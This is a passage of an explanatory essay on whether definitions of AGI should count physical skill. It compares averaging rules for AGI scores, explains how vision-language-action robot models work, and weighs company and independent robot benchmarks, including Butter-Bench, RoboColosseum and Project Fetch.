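The number p controls how far a high score can compensate for a low one. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0, the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n scores. When p is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which low scores pull down further. For a system with one score of 100 and one of 25, the three means are 62.5, 50 and 40. As p falls towards minus infinity, the result approaches the lowest score.

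The geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so a single zero makes it zero. The imaginary system with ten scores of 90 and one of zero has an arithmetic mean of 81.8 per cent but a geometric mean of zero.

Fourati thought that neither extreme was useful alone. The arithmetic mean hides serious gaps, while the strictest means give no credit for real but uneven progress. His measure is the average of AGIₚ over all values of p from −1 to 1. He applied it to the domain scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a total of 58 for GPT-5 where the original table adds up to 57:

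| Averaging rule | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| p = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (p = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| p = −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 0% | 0% |
| Fourati's measure | 7% | 24% |

GPT-5 scored zero for storing long-term memories, which would make its geometric mean zero. Fourati avoided this by replacing each zero with a tiny positive number, which gives GPT-5 a geometric mean of 16. The result is too sensitive to the number chosen. Making that number a hundred times smaller would reduce the mean to about 10.

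Fourati supports his measure by noting that GPT-5's 24 per cent is closer than 58 per cent to its results on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract reasoning puzzles on which one version of the model scored about 18 per cent. This is weak evidence, because ARC-AGI-2 doesn't test the balance between ten abilities, and there are so many benchmarks that results on some of them will be close to almost any score. The better argument for a stricter average is that abilities depend on one another, so a system that can't retain anything it learns will also struggle with long projects that mostly require reasoning.

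Fourati did not add a physical domain, but his formula works with any list of abilities. If the imaginary system scored zero in an added physical domain, its overall score would fall from 90 per cent to about 35 on his measure, compared with a fall of about 8 points under the ordinary average. Including physical skill therefore matters little under the ordinary average but is nearly decisive under Fourati's stricter measure. The formula can't be used to decide whether physical skill belongs on the list, because a missing sense of smell would lower the score just as much.

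Hendrycks and colleagues set AGI at a score of 100 per cent, which under any of these averages requires 100 per cent in every domain. Adding even one physical domain would therefore make physical skill a condition of AGI. The choice of average would affect only how far from AGI a system without that skill appears to be.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a separate term, "Replacement AI", for an AI that does almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people, so that human labour becomes economically obsolete. The "almost all" threshold is close to the one in Patel's ultimate definition and stricter than the "most" in OpenAI's Charter.

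### DeepMind's 2026 framework

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a later proposal from Google DeepMind, restores control of a body to the list of abilities. It divides general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation, attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the basic ones.

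Burnell and colleagues define "generation" as producing outputs, including motor movements as well as speech, text and computer control. Their appendix lists motor control as a separate ability and defines it as "the ability to control a body or robotic actuators". They count carrying out an action as generation, but deciding which action to take as reasoning and planning. On the coffee errand, deciding to pour slowly would be planning, and tilting the pot smoothly would be generation.

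"Levels of AGI" treated physical tasks as optional in 2023, but the 2026 paper includes motor control among the abilities that "a generally intelligent system should be expected to exhibit". Morris, Legg and Allan Dafoe worked on both papers. Google's announcement of the 2026 framework, *Measuring progress toward AGI*, also mentions "actions" among the outputs but doesn't explain the change.

The two papers are compatible if motor control can be tested without a physical task, for example by having a system steer a simulated arm. On that reading, DeepMind still doesn't require AGI to make a real cup of coffee, but it does expect some of the motor control needed to make one.

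The expectation is also fairly tentative. Burnell and colleagues call the framework a starting point and think some aspects of human cognition probably won't be relevant to AI. They leave touch, smell and temperature out of the detailed list because it is unclear how important these senses are for intelligence, but they note that all three could be very useful to a system that helps with cooking or manufacturing.

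Burnell and colleagues propose giving a system the same tasks, under the same conditions, as a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. For each faculty, they would report the percentage of people the system outperformed. A score below the human median in any faculty would indicate a significant weakness. They argue that a system that lags behind people in even one faculty can't match the generality of human intelligence. This standard is much closer to Fourati's stricter averages than to the arithmetic mean.

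However, motor control is only one part of the generation faculty, and they haven't settled how to combine the parts. Generation covers text, audio, actions and internal thoughts, and actions cover motor control, computer control and tool use. If the parts had equal weight at each level, motor control would make up a third of a quarter, or one twelfth, of the generation score. Despite the strict rule between faculties, a system that couldn't control a body at all might still beat most people on generation as a whole, because better writing and speech could make up for it.

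Most of the tests don't exist yet. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the benchmarks for attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, and Google launched a competition to fill them. We won't know how much motor control will count in practice until someone writes the tests for generation, the category that includes it.

### An audit that does not ask about the body

With so many definitions in circulation, Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, proposed a procedure for judging whether a definition is fit to settle public claims that AGI has arrived. He scores definitions as low, partial or high on five criteria:

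- whether competent people could turn the definition into a test and agree on the result;
- whether it requires breadth across different domains, chosen in advance;
- whether it states how autonomous the system must be;
- whether it specifies the standard of comparison, such as the average adult or an expert;
- whether the rule keeps the same meaning over time.

A sixth part records who wrote the definition, who profits from the verdict, who certifies it and who may change the rule. Aguilera Briones doesn't score this part, because a company's stake in the verdict doesn't make its definition wrong.

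He then applied the procedure to the strong claim that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions that count performance on a chosen set of tasks. It failed under the "Levels of AGI" and CHC-based approaches, and under definitions that measure how efficiently a system learns new skills. The result was unclear under economic definitions without evidence that AI was replacing workers. His evidence dates from 2024 and 2025, so the result doesn't cover the systems of late 2026. He also chose and scored the definitions himself, and nobody has yet checked whether other people would give the same scores.

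None of the criteria concerns whether a definition includes physical tasks. Breadth comes closest, but a definition could satisfy it with ten purely mental domains, as long as they differed enough and its supporters didn't change them after seeing a system's results. Aguilera Briones gives the OpenAI Charter only a partial score on breadth, because whoever applies its definition must still choose which occupations to count. One of the largest choices this leaves open is whether to include cleaners and roofers.

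## How robot-control models work and what they can do, 2022–2026

In 2023, the same year Morris and colleagues made physical tasks optional for AGI, Google announced a new kind of robot controller called RT-2. Google took a large language model that could also interpret images and trained it to generate a robot's movements directly, according to Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*. Google called it a vision-language-action model, meaning a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Many companies have since entered robotics, and most of their robots run on models with the same basic architecture.

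RT-2 had billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), compared with 35 million in Google's previous model. It could also use what it had learned from the web. In one test, the researchers put a can of Coca-Cola on a counter beside photographs of three celebrities and told the robot to move the can to Taylor Swift. It did, although she had never appeared in its robot training data. The test is much better evidence of understanding than of dexterity, because the new part of the task was recognising Swift and the movement was simple.

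### One cycle of control

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, a company that develops control models for many kinds of robot. The model controls a robot in roughly these steps:

1. The robot's cameras, usually one at the front and one on each wrist, take pictures. The model receives these together with earlier frames and the angles of the robot's joints.
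2. The model also receives text giving the whole task, such as peeling vegetables, and the next step, such as picking up the peeler. Another network can choose the step, or a person can.
3. A pretrained vision-language network encodes the pictures and text as lists of numbers that represent their content. It has about 4 billion parameters and started as Gemma 3, a Google model that had already learned from text and images.
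4. A smaller network, the action expert, uses those numbers to generate the robot's next 50 movements. On most of the company's robots, these last one second.
5. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 movements, then switches to a new set based on more recent pictures.

The motors therefore receive 50 commands a second, but the model revises its plan only two or three times a second. That is probably fast enough for a robot pouring coffee to slow down as the cup fills, but it may be too slow for the robot to catch a cup that has started to tip.

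The model takes 38 to 127 milliseconds to generate a set of movements, depending on how much extra information it uses. The robot can't stop while it waits, so it continues with the previous set. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training, which taught the model to continue smoothly from movements already under way.

An instruction such as "open the fridge door" leaves out how to hold the handle. Ai and colleagues therefore added a third network that draws how the scene should look a few seconds later, for example with the gripper closed around the handle. Each picture takes 1.25 seconds to generate on four powerful processors, and the system makes a new one every four seconds or whenever the next step changes. The pictures were especially useful when the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge after training that only included moving it from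 the fridge to the microwave.

This design complicates the distinction between cognitive and physical tasks. Choosing to pick up the peeler is clearly cognitive, but the action expert also only processes information, and the motors move the robot. If we count controlling a body as part of AI, as Hernández-Orallo does, the action expert is as much a part of the system's intelligence as the network that reads the instruction.

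### Movements as tokens and from noise

RT-2 generated movements the way a language model generates text, by choosing tokens one after another from a fixed list. In a language model, the tokens are usually words or parts of words. For a robot, engineers can divide each joint's range into small intervals and give each interval a token. If a joint turns through 256 degrees and there are 256 intervals, each token specifies the joint's position to within one degree.

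This lets a robot use a language model with little modification, but it is slow for long or detailed movements. A robot with two six-jointed arms, each with a gripper, needs 14 numbers to describe its position, so a set of 50 movements contains 700 numbers. If the model needed a hundredth of a second for each token, it would take seven seconds to plan one second of movement.

The action expert in π0.7 generates all the numbers together by flow matching, a method that turns random numbers into a movement in a few steps. In its simplest form, training mixes a recorded movement with random noise:

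x = (1 − τ) · noise + τ · movement.

When τ is 0, x is pure noise, and when τ is 1, x is the recorded movement. The network takes x, τ and the encoded pictures and text as input, and learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, which is movement − noise. To control the robot, the model starts with fresh noise and repeatedly shifts it a short way in the predicted direction.

Suppose the right angle for one joint is 30 degrees and the random starting value is −10. The direction is then +40. Ai and colleagues use five steps, so each would add 8 degrees and the fifth would reach 30. In practice the network isn't given the right angle, so it has to estimate the direction again at each step. Diffusion, a closely related method, also starts with noise and gradually removes it.

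Generating a movement from noise avoids averaging different demonstrations together. If half the demonstrators reach round the left of a bottle and half round the right, a network trained only to minimise its average error may aim between the two and knock the bottle over. With flow matching, the starting noise can lead to either route. Tokens can also represent both routes, so the main advantage of flow matching over tokens is that it produces fine, continuous movements quickly.

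Physical Intelligence still uses tokens to train π0.7. The model's large vision-language network learns to predict movements in a compact token code, while the action expert learns by flow matching. Errors in the action expert's output do not alter the larger network, which makes that network's training more stable. The robot uses only the action expert's movements.

### Learning from people and from practice

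Most training begins with teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot while it records camera images and its movements. The operator may wear a virtual-reality headset or move a small copy of the robot's arm. The policy then learns from these recordings to assign a high probability to what the person did in each situation.

A policy trained by imitation can copy mistakes and slow work along with everything else, so companies have usually kept only their best recordings. Ai and colleagues instead kept poor and failed attempts, and labelled each recording with its speed, a quality score from 1 to 5, and the points where the robot made a mistake. When the robot is working, the model receives a request for quality 5, no mistakes and a speed near the fast end of the recordings.

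To test the labels, Ai and colleagues trained eight models to fold T-shirts and shorts. They trained one model with labels and one without on each of four datasets: the best 30, 50 and 80 per cent of their recordings, and the full set. The models with labels kept improving as lower-quality recordings were added, while those without labels could get worse. This is good evidence that failed attempts are useful training data when labels distinguish them from successes, although it comes from only one kind of task.

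A policy can also improve through reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used to train its robot hand in simulation. In November 2025, Physical Intelligence announced π*0.6, a model that used reinforcement learning to increase real robots' success rate and throughput (successes per hour). According to The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025), the company said its latest model could double throughput on tasks such as making espresso.

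Reinforcement learning had produced a separate specialist for each task. For π0.7, Ai and colleagues added recordings of the specialists' attempts to the training data so one general model could learn from all of them. π0.7 matched the specialists at making espresso, building boxes and folding laundry, and had higher throughput at box building and the hardest laundry. It did worse on these tasks when the team removed either the labels or the recordings of robots working autonomously.

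All this still requires many robots and operators, and Zaremba gave a shortage of data as the main reason for closing OpenAI's robotics team. Several companies now hope to make up for the shortage with videos of people. Dyna Robotics (2026) announced a model pretrained on more than a million hours of first-person video, equal to about 170 years of waking life. The company claims that more pretraining, with the same task-specific data, raised success on precise manufacturing tasks from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. In one case, 13 minutes of additional data were enough for a pair of robot hands to twist open a bottle cap.

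Helix 2.5, a system from the humanoid robot maker Figure, completed 56 per cent of household trials in unfamiliar homes after pretraining on a dataset of human behaviour. An otherwise comparable model without that pretraining completed 9 per cent, and Market Business News reports that both received the same task-specific data. Video of people doing ordinary work may be the kind of natural data source that Zaremba saw as one way forward for robots. But Figure's and Dyna's results both come from companies that sell robots or robot software, and Dyna's figures are from a press release.

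Pretrained models still have to be adapted to each job. In October 2026, Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced a trial version of a service in which other companies upload their own recordings and Physical Intelligence fine-tunes one of its latest models for their robots on its own computers. The company argues that a general model greatly reduces the data and effort this takes, but doesn't claim that it eliminates them.

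### What the companies report

Physical Intelligence's espresso test covers much of the physical side of the coffee errand. To succeed, the robot must dispense and tamp the coffee grounds, lock the filter into the right part of the machine, make a double espresso, put the cup on a saucer and move it to the right. Ai and colleagues report that success rates are often above 90 per cent for tasks in the training data, which included espresso. The robot did not have to find the kitchen or learn to use an unfamiliar machine.

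A separate test used 14 scenarios in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in the training data. Each scenario had three to six instructions for tidying things away, using furniture or cleaning up spills. The model did much better than the company's earlier ones, but its score was the share of individual instructions it followed, and a robot can score well on that measure while rarely completing a whole sequence.

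For several other tasks, Ai and colleagues report progress instead of success. In one, the robot must drive through a self-closing door, and it can earn one point each for opening the door, getting far enough inside for the door to close, and not bumping into the doorway. A robot that opened the door every time but never went through would score 33 per cent. Progress scores are useful for comparing models that all fail, but a householder mainly wants to know how often the robot finishes the job.

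The most direct comparison with people involved folding a shirt. Physical Intelligence had collected its laundry data on small, light robots and then tested π0.7 on a pair of much heavier industrial arms, for which it had no laundry data at all. Ten of the company's most experienced operators attempted the same task by teleoperating the heavy arms, three times each and without practice. The operators succeeded 80.6 per cent of the time and the model 80 per cent. (Thirty trials can't produce exactly 80.6 per cent, so that figure must be something other than a simple count.)

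The model also changed its technique. Operators of the small robots had tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas on the heavy arms the model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited those arms better. This suggests it had learned something more general than a fixed sequence of movements. But the people it was compared with were using clumsy arms that they couldn't feel, and had never folded a shirt with them before. Matching these people is much easier than matching a person who folds a shirt by hand. The comparison also measured only success, not speed.

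Success rates were usually between 60 and 80 per cent on tasks, or combinations of task and robot, that were not in the training data. Ai and colleagues admit that it is hard to know which tasks are truly new, because a dataset this large may contain related skills that nobody has noticed. Some longer tasks required human help. To cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, the robot first needed a person to tell it each step, such as opening the fryer. The team then trained another network on those spoken instructions so that it could replace the person, and the robot did about as well as before.

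Robots running these models have also begun to do paid work. RoboHorizon's *Physical Intelligence AI Hits 92% Autonomy in Real-World Robot Trials* (2026) reports, citing Physical Intelligence co-founder Sergey Levine, that a robot at a commercial laundry ran without human help 92 per cent of the time. A robot can work without help and still fold badly, so this figure is not a success rate.

Levine also said that a warehouse robot packaged 165 items an hour, or one every 22 seconds. A business that packs online orders with Physical Intelligence's models says on that company's website that ordinary automation had failed at this job because engineers can't program every case in advance. The items vary, the packaging bends, and the workflow changes. The business also says that speed and reliability improved considerably with each new model, but it is a partner of Physical Intelligence and gives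 no error rate.

Figure's trials are the most relevant to housework because the homes and the objects in them were new to the robots. But the robots had already trained elsewhere to make beds, fold towels and tidy, and Gulf News reports that Figure used a fixed version of the system for each task. The trials therefore tested only whether the robots could do three known chores in new places. Figure said that the robots could recover from mistakes without direct human help.

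The number of trials matters as well as the number of homes. If the robots had attempted each chore once in every home, there would have been 90 trials, and chance could plausibly have moved the result by about 10 percentage points either way, which is too little to explain the difference between 56 and 9 per cent. Even a result 10 points higher than 56 per cent would not be good enough for a product, and Figure itself cautions that general humanoid robotics is not a solved problem.

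An older Figure robot did better at a more predictable job. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW plant in South Carolina in 2025, it picked up sheet-metal parts and placed them for welding. It moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, an average of one every 50 seconds. Market Business News's summary of BMW's account also mentions safety barriers, partitions and better wireless coverage, so the factory had to be adapted for the robot too.

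*What "Safe Robot" Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives humanoid robot shipments of about 2,500 in 2024 and a projected total of around 82,000 for 2026. These figures show that people are buying the robots, but they don't measure what the robots can do. For example, the home robot NEO costs $20,000, and its maker promises only basic autonomy at first.

### Why videos are weak evidence

A company that makes a video can choose which attempt to show. If a robot succeeds in only one attempt out of ten and the company films 22 attempts, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one will succeed (1 − 0.9²²), and viewers of that one film could not distinguish the robot from a reliable one. Viewers can misjudge speed just as easily. Physical Intelligence labels one of its customer videos as playing at twice the normal speed, but a sped-up clip without a label could make a robot seem much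 faster than it is.

A video also can't show how similar the scene is to the robot's training. A kitchen that looks ordinary to us may be one where the robot has practised for weeks with the same cups. A robot that succeeds there may fail if the lighting, the camera position or an object's starting position changes.

Counting successes is much better, but a small number of trials gives an imprecise estimate. If a robot succeeds in 20 of 25 trials, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 percentage points, so its true success rate could be 65 or 95 per cent. Researchers often run few trials because each one requires a working robot and someone to put the objects back.

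### Independent tests

One solution is to share the work among laboratories. In RoboArena, a 2025 project, evaluators at seven academic institutions tested policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator chose a task and ran two policies one after the other without knowing which was which. The project collected 612 comparisons. Its rankings matched a much more exhaustive evaluation more closely than single-site rankings did.

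*RoboColosseum* (Nguyen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) extended this approach to four kinds of robot and 124 sites, including homes, offices, libraries, food courts and factories in Singapore, Malaysia and China. Between 17 September and 28 October 2026, paid operators made 5,699 comparisons, each between two runs of the same task. They tested five vision-language-action models and three general-purpose AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The general-purpose models were competitive with the specialised ones.

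In the main part of the study, the Open Track, none of the systems received training for its specific task. An operator invented a feasible task using the available objects, rated its difficulty from 1 to 10, and ran two anonymous systems on it from the same starting position.

Because the tasks varied so much, a simple success rate might favour a system that happened to get easy ones. Nguyen and colleagues therefore estimated the ability of each system and the difficulty of each task together, with a formula from educational testing called the Rasch model:

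P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − β))).

Here θ is the system's ability and β is the task's difficulty. The chance of success is 50 per cent when the two are equal and about 9 per cent when the difficulty is greater by 2.3. The estimate of a task's difficulty rises if both systems fail at it and falls if both succeed. Most tasks had only one pair of runs, so the operator's rating is used as a starting estimate.

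These estimates rank the systems, but the plain success rates better show how far robots lag behind people. No system succeeded more than 13 per cent of the time in any of six categories, from picking things up to using tools. Across all systems, the success rate was 30.7 per cent on tasks rated 1 to 4 for difficulty and 0.4 per cent on those rated 9 or 10. Average progress fell from 56.6 to 3.5 per cent between these two groups, so most attempts at the hardest tasks failed near the beginning.

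Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well the five vision-language-action models could learn a task. For each task, every model received the same 100 teleoperated demonstrations, recorded on the robot and in the place used for the test. Each robot had five tasks of its own, with 25 trials planned per task, so every percentage below is out of 125 planned trials. On the two-armed robot, the evaluators stopped LingBot-VLA v2 after one trial with a drawer and GR00T N1.7 after nine with a microwave, for safety reasons. The trials they didn't run count as failures.

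| Robot | GR00T N1.7 | π0.5 | MolmoAct2 | G0.5 | LingBot-VLA v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SO-101, a cheap single arm | 82.4% | 77.6% | 59.2% | 40.0% | 36.8% |
| Franka, a research arm | 42.4% | 84.0% | 54.4% | 16.0% | 40.8% |
| Bimanual-YAM, two arms | 20.0% | 93.6% | 49.6% | 75.2% | 30.4% |
| Unitree G1, a humanoid | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Physical Intelligence's π0.5, released in April 2025, did especially well on the two-armed robot. It opened a microwave, swept up with a dustpan and cleared a table in every trial, but stacked cups in only 72 per cent. Models from the same family scored below 14 per cent in every category of the Open Track. The tasks and model versions differed, so practice from demonstrations can't account for the whole gap. Still, someone who saw only the two-armed robot after its 100 demonstrations would badly overestimate what it could do in an unfamiliar room.

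Success in one setting also did not reliably predict success in another. On the Franka arm, π0.5 came last of the five models in the Open Track and first after the demonstrations. LingBot-VLA v2 opened a drawer in all 25 trials but never put a marker in its holder, while MolmoAct2 never opened the drawer but put the marker away in 22 of 25 trials. A person who can do one of these tasks can normally do the other, so a single impressive skill is much weaker evidence of general ability in a robot than in a person.

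The humanoid had to put a plate in a rack, carry a box, fold a towel, load a washing machine and hang up keys. None of its 625 trials succeeded, and average progress ranged from 13.3 to 23.2 per cent. Figure's results also involved a humanoid folding towels, but the two sets of results don't contradict each other, because the robots, the policies and the amount of training were all different. The gap between them shows that a success rate for one humanoid is little evidence about humanoids in general.

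RoboColosseum did not test π0.7 or Helix 2.5, so the best systems from Physical Intelligence and Figure may do considerably better than those in the study. Operators also chose the tasks, and easier ones would have led to higher success rates.

The study isn't fully independent either. Several of its researchers had also worked on MolmoAct2, which had the highest estimated score among the vision-language-action models in all six categories. Two of the robots used versions of the models trained on MolmoAct2's data. The operators didn't know which system they were watching, so deliberate favouritism is unlikely, but this doesn't remove any advantage that comes from the data. Such a bias would affect the ranking more than the main finding, since even MolmoAct2 succeeded only 6 to 13 per cent of the time.

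The rankings need many trials to become stable. Random samples of about 1,100 comparisons ordered 90 per cent of pairs the same way as the final ranking, and reaching 95 per cent took more than 4,700. For the SO-101 arm, Nguyen and colleagues split the sites randomly into two halves, which agreed on only 59 per cent of pairs, little better than the 50 per cent expected by chance. A few dozen trials are therefore weak evidence that one robot model has overtaken another.

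### Factories and driverless cars

Machines already do some physical tasks well. About five million industrial robots were working in 2025, 9 per cent more than the year before, according to International Federation of Robotics figures cited by Market Business News. Most are built for a single job, such as spray-painting cars or assembling circuit boards. Factories use them because they can repeat a precise movement all day, which people find difficult and tiring.

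Nilsson would not have counted these machines as progress towards human-level AI, because nobody can teach them another job. Like the factory robots of the 1960s, they depend on surroundings that engineers control. BMW's humanoid worked in similarly controlled surroundings.

Driverless cars are stronger counter-evidence, because nobody can arrange a city street to suit a robot. Rachman and colleagues count driverless taxis among the robots already in use in big cities. Driving is a physical task that requires perception and quick reactions among pedestrians and other drivers, who may act unexpectedly. Moravec considered such abilities much harder for machines than chess.

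But driving is easier than housework in several ways. A car's controls are mainly steering, accelerating and braking, whereas a two-armed robot has to coordinate 14 numbers and OpenAI's robot hand could move in 24 independent ways. Housework consists largely of touching things, often soft, slippery or fragile ones, while a driver mainly tries to avoid contact. Roads also have lanes, signs and rules that are much the same from one street to the next. Developers can collect data from people who are driving anyway, without having to teach anyone to teleoperate a new machine.

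Driving is harder in that it requires more reliability, since a mistake can kill someone. Rachman and colleagues give the example of a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. If 99 per cent of them go as intended, it makes 100 mistakes a day. To average less than one, it would need a reliability above 99.99 per cent. A dropped towel doesn't matter much, but a robot that helps an elderly person out of bed would need reliability closer to that of a driverless taxi than to the 56 per cent that Figure reported for its chores.

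Industrial robots and driverless taxis each have a fairly narrow job, a body designed for it and years of engineering devoted to it. Narayanan's distinction between closed and open domains explains robots' success in factories well, but it doesn't fully explain the taxis, because streets are at least partly open. Robots still lack the ability to handle many different objects in unfamiliar places, which is most of what the coffee test requires. A definition of AGI that excludes every physical task because "robots lag" also excludes driving and factory work, where the lag is much smaller or has disappeared.

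## Experiments that separate reasoning, control and hardware, 2019–2026

A robot that spills coffee may have misjudged how full the cup was, moved its arm badly, or had a gripper too weak to hold the pot. A success rate does not distinguish between these causes. To find which one is responsible, researchers can replace one part of the system with something they know works and see whether the failure goes away.

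In OpenAI's 2019 Rubik's cube experiment, an ordinary program chose the moves, so poor reasoning about the puzzle could not explain any of the robot hand's failures. When the team switched from sensors inside the cube to cameras alone, the share of trials in which the best policy got at least halfway through the solution fell from 60 to 20 per cent. Some of the failures with cameras therefore probably came from misreading the cube rather than handling it badly.

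Hendrycks and colleagues left motor skills and touch out of their definition of AGI, saying they wanted to measure the mind and not its actuators or sensors. This omission is harmless if robots fail at housework mainly because of weak motors and poor sensors, but if they fail even with bodies that are good enough for the job, the definition leaves out more than hardware.

### Language models as drivers

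Many robots use one network to decide on the next step and another to produce the movements. In *Butter-Bench*, Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues (2025) at the company Andon Labs tested only the decision-making. They used a small wheeled robot with a camera and a laser range-finder but no arms. The robot's own software built a map, avoided obstacles and drove to any point a language model chose, so the model only had to pick high-level actions, such as turning by 45 degrees, taking a photograph or sending someone a message.

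The overall job was to pass the butter to someone in another room. Sharrock and colleagues divided it into five smaller tasks and also tested a version of the whole delivery:

- **Search.** Drive from the charging dock to the entrance and find some packages.
- **Identify.** Work out from pictures which package probably contains butter. One bag has a label about keeping its contents cold.
- **Notice absence.** Drive to a user who has moved, notice that nobody is there and ask where they are.
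- **Wait.** Stay until the user confirms that they have taken the butter.
- **Plan.** Reach a distant place in hops of at most 4 metres.
- **Whole delivery.** Collect the butter in the kitchen, deliver it to a marked place and return to the dock within 15 minutes, with no limit on the length of each hop.

Each model attempted each task five times. For comparison, three people did the same tasks through a web page that gave them the same tools. They did not know the tasks or the layout of the building beforehand. Andon Labs' post, *LLM robots can't pass butter*, confirms that the three people steered the robot exactly as a model would.

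| | Search | Identify | Notice absence | Wait | Plan | Whole delivery | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100% | 40% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 60% | 40% | 37% |
| GPT-5 | 60% | 60% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 40% | 30% |
| Gemini ER 1.5 | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 27% |
| Grok 4 | 20% | 80% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 40% | 23% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 7% |
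| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 67% | 100% | 100% | 95% |

The ranking of the models means little, since Gemini 2.5 Pro beat Claude Opus 4.1 by only one success in 30 runs. The gap between models and people is far too large to be chance, and the robot's wheels and camera can't explain it, because the people used the same ones.

Most of the failures were plainly cognitive. When planning a route, the models repeatedly chose points in a straight line towards the target, ignoring walls. Sharrock and colleagues attributed Claude's 60 per cent on this task to luck, because the robot sometimes drifted round the corner after several failed attempts. Grok 4 announced that the butter had arrived and drove back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could reply. Claude correctly suspected which bag held the butter but turned the robot too far while trying to get a better look, became disoriented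 and gave up.

Claude's failure with the bag also shows that reasoning and movement are hard to separate completely. The model chose the angles itself, so it had to roughly predict how its turns would change the view. In another incident, a model drove towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning and went over the edge.

Gemini ER 1.5, which Google trained specifically for reasoning about robots, scored lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro. Sharrock and colleagues conclude that this training did not help on their tasks. The comparison is weak because Google did not say which version of Gemini it started from, and the response times suggest that version was smaller than 2.5 Pro.

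Andon Labs does not appear to have published results for any 2026 model, so the scores describe systems that are now more than a year old. The scores also don't show that reasoning is what holds back household robots. Sharrock and colleagues think movement is the bottleneck in jobs such as unloading a dishwasher. They cite Figure's use of a fairly small language model, with 7 billion parameters, for planning in its Helix system, which suggests that a more capable one was not yet necessary. But small models also respond faster, so Figure may have chosen one for speed.

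### A robot dog and a beach ball

Another experiment, Anthropic's *Project Fetch* (2025), measured how much language models could help people who knew little about robots. Eight of the company's employees spent a day that August trying to make four-legged robots fetch beach balls. Four could use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the other four could not. Both groups began by steering a robot with the manufacturer's hand controller. Then they had to connect a computer to it, get data from its sensors, write a program to steer it and, finally, write one that would make it find and fetch the ball on its own.

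The team with Claude completed seven of the eight tasks and the other team six. On the tasks that both completed, the team with Claude took about half as long. Claude helped most with connecting to the robot and its sensors. The team without Claude believed a false claim they found online, rejected the easiest method and eventually needed a hint from the organisers. That team was faster at some other tasks, including writing the steering program. With only two teams, some of these differences may reflect who was on each team.

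Neither team got its robot dog to fetch the ball autonomously. The team with Claude got its dog to find the ball, walk to it and push it around, but not bring it back.

Before that experiment, Anthropic had tested whether Claude Opus 4.1 could do the tasks alone, but it got stuck connecting to the robot. Anthropic tried again with Claude Opus 4.7 in a second phase. Ilie, Freeman and Troy (2026) report in *Project Fetch* that the newer model took 9 minutes 35 seconds to complete the four tasks that both human teams had finished. The team with Claude had taken 181 minutes and the team without it 361. A researcher plugged in the laptop and approved the model's commands but did not otherwise help. This result is a good reason not to treat the 2025 Butter-Bench scores as current.

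Opus 4.7 still failed to fetch the ball. Its program could get the dog behind the ball and knock it towards the start, but couldn't control the ball well enough to bring it back. People using the hand controller had managed this after some practice, by watching where the ball went and adjusting the next push, so the dog's body was adequate for the task. A researcher with more robotics experience than the original volunteers also programmed the dog to fetch the ball by itself.

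That leaves control as the most likely cause of the failure. The comparison with the hand controller is a little unfair to Claude, because people using it could correct each push as it happened, while Claude had to write a program to do it. The volunteers also failed to write one. Ilie and colleagues think current models would very probably succeed with more time and supporting software. They also point out that none of the tasks involved the lowest level of control, such as learning to move the dog's legs.

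### A person in place of the policy

In teleoperation, a person controls the robot in place of the policy, and the hardware stays the same. If the person can complete a task that the policy cannot, the motors and grippers did not cause the policy's failure.

In the RoboColosseum study, five vision-language-action models failed every trial on the humanoid, although each had learned from 100 demonstrations per task that people had recorded by operating the robot. Those demonstrations were presumably successful, since they were used as training data, so the humanoid's body was capable of putting a plate in a rack, folding a towel and hanging up keys, even though the models could not make it do so.

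On easy tasks, policies can perform almost as well as the operators who trained them. In *Teleopit* (2026), operators made a humanoid pick up a bottle and put it in an adjacent box, and succeeded in 96 of 100 attempts. Two policies trained on the successful recordings succeeded in 18 and 19 of 20 trials. The better one was GR00T N1.7, one of the models that scored zero on RoboColosseum's humanoid. With so few trials, chance could explain the gap between the policies and the operators. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 also matched its operators at folding a shirt with unfamiliar arms.

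When a human operator completes a task with a robot, that is stronger evidence that the robot's motors are good enough for the task than that its sensors are. Operators often stand nearby and watch with their own eyes, while the policy depends on the robot's cameras. Butter-Bench avoided this problem by giving people and models the same pictures.

The success rate can also hide how much worse the robot's body is than a person's. *Failure-Aware Bimanual Teleoperation via Conservative Value Guided Assistance* (2026) compared several ways of controlling a pair of robot arms with a human baseline. The human baseline and the best teleoperation method both picked up a pen in all 40 trials, but the human baseline took about 7 seconds and teleoperation took 31. Operators using that method also succeeded in all 40 trials of pouring water, taking about 78 seconds each time. A pair of robot arms can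 therefore do the pouring in the coffee errand, though slowly, if a person controls them.

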